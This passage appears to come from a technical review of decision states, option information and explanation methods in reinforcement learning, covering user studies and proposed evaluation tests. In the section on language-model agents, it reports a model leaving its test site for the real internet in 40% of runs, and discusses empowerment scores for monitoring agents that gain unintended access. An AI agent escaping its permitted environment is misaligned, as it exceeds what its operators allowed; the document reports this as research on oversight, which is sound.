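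This extraction needs no new reward, but the original networks were trained with reward, which also defined the runs. The options sped up learning on related tasks, and in the hardest four-room task only the agent that used them learned the best policy. The published averages leave out the worst fifth of each method's training runs, so they overstate every method's reliability.

Alikhasi and Lelis's Combo Grid shows whether the boundaries mark choices. To move one cell, the agent has to enter four actions in the right order:

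| Move | Actions |
|---|---|
| Down | 0, 2, 2, 1 |
| Up | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Right | 1, 2, 1, 0 |
| Left | 1, 0, 2, 2 |

If all four moves are equally likely, the first action carries 1 bit of information about the move, the second carries another, and the last two carry none. The decision states are therefore at the first two actions. But one learned option lasts two steps, and the agent runs it twice to move up, once for "0, 0" and once for "1, 1", so the boundary between the runs comes when the move is already determined. Elsewhere the same option finishes a move to the left and starts a move up. Another option lasts four steps and covers whole moves, but it goes down, right or left depending on the agent's position, so a reader can't tell the direction from the option's number.

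### Pivotal moments in language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, work with recordings of language models that browse websites and use software. Their "empowerment" is the mutual information between a later state and a single action, instead of a whole option, under the agent's actual behaviour. An action a in state s scores

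E[log (P(s*|s,a) / P(s*|s))],

where s* is a randomly chosen later state in the run. In a corridor where the agent always takes the same action, the two probabilities are equal and the score is zero, with or without a bend. At a crossroads where the agent turns left half the time and otherwise goes straight on, each action scores 1 bit if the two routes never meet.

Since the same web page can be worded in many ways, the program can't simply count states. It trains networks to distinguish text that came later in a run from text taken from other runs, first with the action given and then without it. The difference between their scores estimates the logarithm. Song and colleagues could also calculate the values directly in a small grid and in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values.

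A high estimate does not always mean useful control. One model left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs on a copy of Reddit. This raised its estimate even though it failed the tasks. In a customer-service test, the smaller models invented invalid commands and got various error messages, which the program counted as influence over the future.

In a test of pivotal moments, the researchers removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and hid the username and password on another page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored an average of 0.268 bits and typing invalid ones −0.094 bits. The score estimates a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so the second figure gives an idea of the size of the estimation error. Most of the evidence comes from the password, and the difference for usernames was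 not statistically significant.

The score compares an action with what this agent usually does, so an agent that always typed the right password would score zero at the login page. If it succeeded three times in four, and success and failure led to entirely different pages, the right password would score 0.42 bits and the wrong one 2 bits. The wrong password would score higher because it is rarer, as with a rare turn. In the experiment, however, the right password scored higher. One possible reason is that the agent made many of its failed attempts before it had found the password, when nothing it typed would have changed much.

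Song and colleagues suggest using such scores to watch for agents that gain more access than their users intended. A login matters for that purpose whatever the agent plans to do next. But every task in this test required the agent to log in, so an observer could not tell from the password entry which task it was pursuing. If we treat tasks as options, the login page is a corridor state, meaning a state that every route passes through.

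## Testing whether decision states help people understand an agent

Modhe and colleagues judged their decision states by eye, as did most other researchers who have called their options or switch points interpretable. Outside participants have evaluated a few related methods, which mark important states or sort states into groups. None of these methods calculates option information, but the studies give some idea of what people can learn from seeing states marked or grouped.

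### Strategic states

In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023) explain a trained agent by dividing its states into groups called meta-states. In each group they mark strategic states, which the agent tends to pass through on its way to other groups.

For any two states, their program finds the path that the agent is most likely to take from one to the other. It then groups states that are connected by likely paths, using eigenvectors of a graph Laplacian. Unlike the graphs behind eigenoptions, this one depends on how the agent behaves. Let C(s,Φ) be the number of these paths that start elsewhere in group Φ, pass through state s and end outside the group. The strategic states g₁, …, g_m of a group are those that maximise

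Σ_i C(g_i,Φ) − λ Σ_{i<j} max[γ(g_i,g_j), γ(g_j,g_i)],

where γ measures how likely the best path between two states is. The first sum favours states that many routes out of the group share. The second, weighted by λ, keeps the strategic states apart. In the group that contains the agent's goal, the goal is the only strategic state.

In a grid of four rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly and the strategic states were the doors. Where a room had one door leading straight to the goal room, the program ranked that door first. Larger environments have too many states to analyse at once, so the program considers only those within a few moves of the agent's current state. In a task with a locked door, it marked a state where the agent faces the key and another where it picks the key up. When the door was unlocked, it marked the states where the agent faces the door and then goes through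 it. In one scene from Pong, the strategic state showed the agent waiting near the bottom of the board while the ball travelled towards the upper wall. Luss and colleagues suggest that the agent was waiting to see where its opponent moved.

A strategic state need not be a decision state, because the method examines only one policy and can't show where options differ. Suppose an agent always walks forward along a corridor of ten cells, which the program divides into two groups of five. The fifth cell lies on 20 paths between the groups, from the four cells before it to the five after it, while the fourth cell lies on only 15. The fifth cell therefore becomes the first strategic state, although the agent has nothing to decide anywhere in the corridor.

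### Eat or hunt

Luss and colleagues tested their explanations on a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost. They trained one agent to eat all the food and another to hunt the ghost, which it can do safely only after eating a pill. Each question showed an explanation of one agent, and participants answered "Eat", "Hunt" or "Unclear".

Ten of the 20 questions used strategic states. They showed rows of game boards, one row for each group of states, with the strategic state highlighted. The other ten used VIPER, a method that approximates a policy with a decision tree. Participants saw five of its rules and boards showing where each rule applied. Before they began, they saw a worked example of each type of explanation. The researchers received 37 responses from people with technical backgrounds, not necessarily in AI, and removed five that were probably duplicates.

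Participants identified the agent's goal more accurately from strategic states than from the rules (p = 0.01). They called fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the rule-based ones. They also rated the strategic states higher for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and ease of understanding.

This is better evidence than a researcher's opinion, because the questions had right answers. But participants knew both possible goals in advance, so someone who guessed would be right half the time. They also didn't have to predict what the agent would do next or where it would end up.

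The comparison with VIPER doesn't show that the strategic states caused the difference either. The boards showed which food Pac-Man had eaten, which is a strong clue to its goal no matter which boards the program picked. Showing some participants randomly chosen boards from the same runs would separate the effect of the strategic states from the effect of seeing the game at all.

The display seems fairly stable. In the appendix to the online version of *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the researchers removed three pieces of food from the starting board and ran the program again. Pac-Man's position in the strategic state moved by only 0.63 cells on average.

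### Critical states

Other methods mark states where the agent's action matters most to its reward. Saulières counts eight works that summarise a policy by its critical states and 13 that use short sequences of behaviour. One of the latter, HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir, 2018), picks out important states and shows what happened just before and after each one. It scores a state by

max_a Q(s,a) − min_a Q(s,a),

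the difference in expected reward between the best and worst actions. Luss and colleagues tried this score in their Pac-Man game. It marked states where Pac-Man was right next to food or close to the ghost. They argue that such states show where a mistake would be costly but not where the agent is heading.

These states can also differ from decision states. At the intersection beside the room full of lava, the option information is zero, but this score is high because a left turn would be disastrous. A method by Amitai and Amir (2022) is more similar to decision states. According to Saulières, it looks for states that reveal performance differences between two policies. It could in principle compare two options of the same agent, although it would still need a reward.

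Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether the agent keeps its own action or takes a random different one. The mask learns to minimise

|η(π) − η(π̄)|,

where η(π̄) is the agent's normal expected reward and η(π) is its expected reward with the random actions. A further requirement makes the mask randomise at least a set share of steps, since it could otherwise preserve the reward by never interfering. The steps where the agent keeps control are the critical ones. In Pong, they are mostly those where the ball is approaching the agent's paddle. *RICE* (2024) simplifies the training by giving the mask a bonus for each random action. Liu (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, also uses masking, but applies it to a network that predicts the agent's total reward from video.

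Cheng and colleagues showed 41 people videos of a simulated game called Kick-And-Defend, with critical steps highlighted by StateMask and three other methods. When asked which explanation best matched their intuition, 71% chose StateMask when the agent played nearly optimally and 59% when it played less well. Cheng and colleagues conclude that their method helps people understand the agent's behaviour better. However, the study measured preference, and people may prefer an explanation because it agrees with what they already believe. Its main improvement over researchers judging their own heatmaps is the larger number of people asked.

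Researchers often infer that a policy is interpretable from its form, without testing whether people understand it. Saulières's survey classes hierarchical policies as "inherently understandable", together with rules, decision trees and programs, although researchers originally developed hierarchical learning to improve performance. Form alone is a weak guide, since the survey also describes a policy made of logical clauses that became harder to interpret because it needed so many of them. Researchers can test claims of interpretability with user studies, and the survey mentions one in which decision trees proved more interpretable than a neural network.

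### Groups of states inside a network

A network trained without options may still organise its states into a hierarchy. Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, looked for such a hierarchy in agents that had learned to play Atari games. They recorded the network's internal activity in many states and used t-SNE to plot the states on a two-dimensional map, with states that produced similar activity close together. They then examined the clusters using hand-defined features, such as the agent's position, and studied how the agent moved between clusters. According to Saulières, they concluded that the network had learned to group states hierarchically. Related work from the same year turned such clusters into a graph showing how likely the agent was to move from one cluster to another.

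Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, object that the scenes in those Atari games are fixed, so states may have clustered because their images looked alike, not because the network had learned to group similar situations. Maps from t-SNE also change with the random seed and the number of states, and someone has to interpret them by hand. Zhang and colleagues instead use games whose layouts change between episodes, and train a small network alongside the agent to place each state on a two-dimensional map and assign it to one of eight groups.

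In Ninja, where the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom on the far right, the groups include making small jumps in the middle of the scene and walking on a ledge before a high jump. Another group covers the final approach to the mushroom, but in one episode the agent stayed in it while walking back and forth on a ledge with no mushroom in sight. Zhang and colleagues found that the wall on the right triggered the behaviour, not the mushroom. A viewer who had seen only successful runs could easily have missed this.

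They also had 15 people watch clips sorted by group, with each person seeing two of three games. The evaluators rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the clips in a group showed the same skill, that the clips matched a given description, and that the skills helped them understand the environment and the agent's decisions. Average scores ranged from 4.10 to 4.50. But the evaluators were given the descriptions and had no alternative grouping to compare. Someone could agree that a set of clips shows small jumps without being able to predict the next jump.

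The groups also differ from options because the state alone determines the group. Anyone who knows the state therefore learns nothing more about the action from the group's number, and option information would be zero everywhere if its formula used groups instead of options. The groups can break an episode into stretches that people can describe, but they can't show where the agent could have pursued something else. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their groups become chaotic when the policy is far from optimal, and that a few groups have two interpretations.

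### Predicting where the agent will end up

A study of decision states could ask people to predict an agent's end state before and after they see the map. In the maze with four dead ends, participants would watch the beginning of a run and then divide 100% probability among the dead ends. The score for each answer could be log₂ of the probability they gave to the correct one.

An ideal observer would score −2 bits before the first junction, −1 bit after the first turn and 0 after the second. Someone who still gave each dead end a 25% chance after the first turn would score −2 bits. The 1-bit difference from the ideal equals the option information at the first junction, so the calculation that produces the map also gives a standard for measuring how much people learn from the agent's behaviour.

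The map can't help before the first turn, because it shows where options differ but not which option is running. It may not help much afterwards either, since people can see the junctions in a drawing of the maze. A harder test would use an intersection where the agent seems to have a choice but doesn't, such as the one beside the lava, with the lava hidden from participants. After watching the agent turn right in one run, someone without the map might expect it to turn left in another. Someone with the map would see that the intersection is unmarked and could infer that the agent turns right there in every run.

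People may also improve through practice alone, so a second group should see a false map between its two sets of predictions. This map should have as many marked cells as the real one, but in random places. Both groups should have the same information about where each option usually ends. Otherwise, a participant who knows that option 3 is running and leads to the kitchen could predict the end state without looking at the map.

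Such a study would need to be fairly large. With 32 people per group, each answering ten questions after seeing their map, and about half the answers right, the groups would have to differ by about 8 percentage points for the difference to be twice its standard error. Answers from the same person are probably correlated, which would raise this figure. The researchers could also let participants stop each run as soon as they felt sure of the end state. If the map helps people see where the agent commits, they should stop soon after the last decision state on the route and less often before it.

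### Using the option only where the map says it matters

A map should also be tested on the agent itself, because a clear map can still leave out an important choice. In a substitution test, the agent follows its option only at marked states and the default policy everywhere else. Researchers measure how often the agent still reaches the option's intended end state. For a learned option, that could be the state where the option most often ends in normal runs.

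A program can follow the default without training another network. At every unmarked state, it draws an option at random, weighted by how likely each option is to be running there, and takes one action from that option's policy. The agent returns to its original option at the next marked state.

In the four-end maze, the default picks a turn at random at each junction. If the agent never turns back after a wrong turn, its success depends on the marked junctions as follows.

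| Marked junctions | Success for the two left-hand options | Success for the two right-hand options | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| First only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| First and right | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each junction left off the map halves the success of the options that have to turn there. More generally, if an option always takes the same route and its moves never fail, its chance of success is at least

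2^(−Σ D),

where the sum covers the unmarked states on its route and D is the option's own score in each, in bits. When only the first junction is marked, each route has one unmarked junction with a score of 1 bit, which gives 2⁻¹, or 50%.

The researchers should report success for each option as well as the average, so that the test can reveal rare turns that averaged maps tend to hide. At the junction where nine options turn left and one turns right, the default turns left 90% of the time. If the map leaves out this junction, average success is still 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, but the option that turns right succeeds only 10% of the time. If one option in a hundred turned right, the average would be 98% and that option would succeed 1% of the time.

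The maps being compared must have the same number of marked states, because marking every state would guarantee the agent's normal success rate but a reader would learn nothing from it. If the agent acts in 30 cells of the maze, marking three at random would give about 30% success on average, against 100% for the three junctions. Bottleneck states would be a more demanding comparison than random cells. The agent's success with no marked states also matters, because when several options share an end state, the default may often reach it by chance.

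StateMask comes close to this test, but it replaces the agent's actions with random ones instead of a default policy's, and it measures reward rather than the end state. Across ten games, the random actions changed the agent's total reward by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at most. Random steps in a long corridor could delay the agent and reduce its reward, so StateMask might mark cells where every option walks forward. Lazy-MDPs use a default policy, but they train the agent to choose where to override it, also based on reward. The substitution test for decision states is therefore still a proposal.

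Cheng and colleagues also ran roughly the reverse test, attacking the agent at the 10% of steps that StateMask ranked most important. In Pong, this cut the agent's win rate by 84.9 percentage points, compared with 36.2 points when they chose the steps by the lazy-gap. For a decision-state map, the reverse test would use the default at marked states and the option everywhere else. If the agent never turns back, its success rate in the four-end maze should fall to 25%.

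The substitution test can also separate differences that affect the end state from those that don't. Suppose two options take the agent out of a room by different doors but both end at the printer. A map would mark the choice of door, but the agent would still reach the printer every time if the default made that choice. The map could omit the choice for someone who only wants to know where the agent will finish, but would need to include it for someone waiting at one of the doors.
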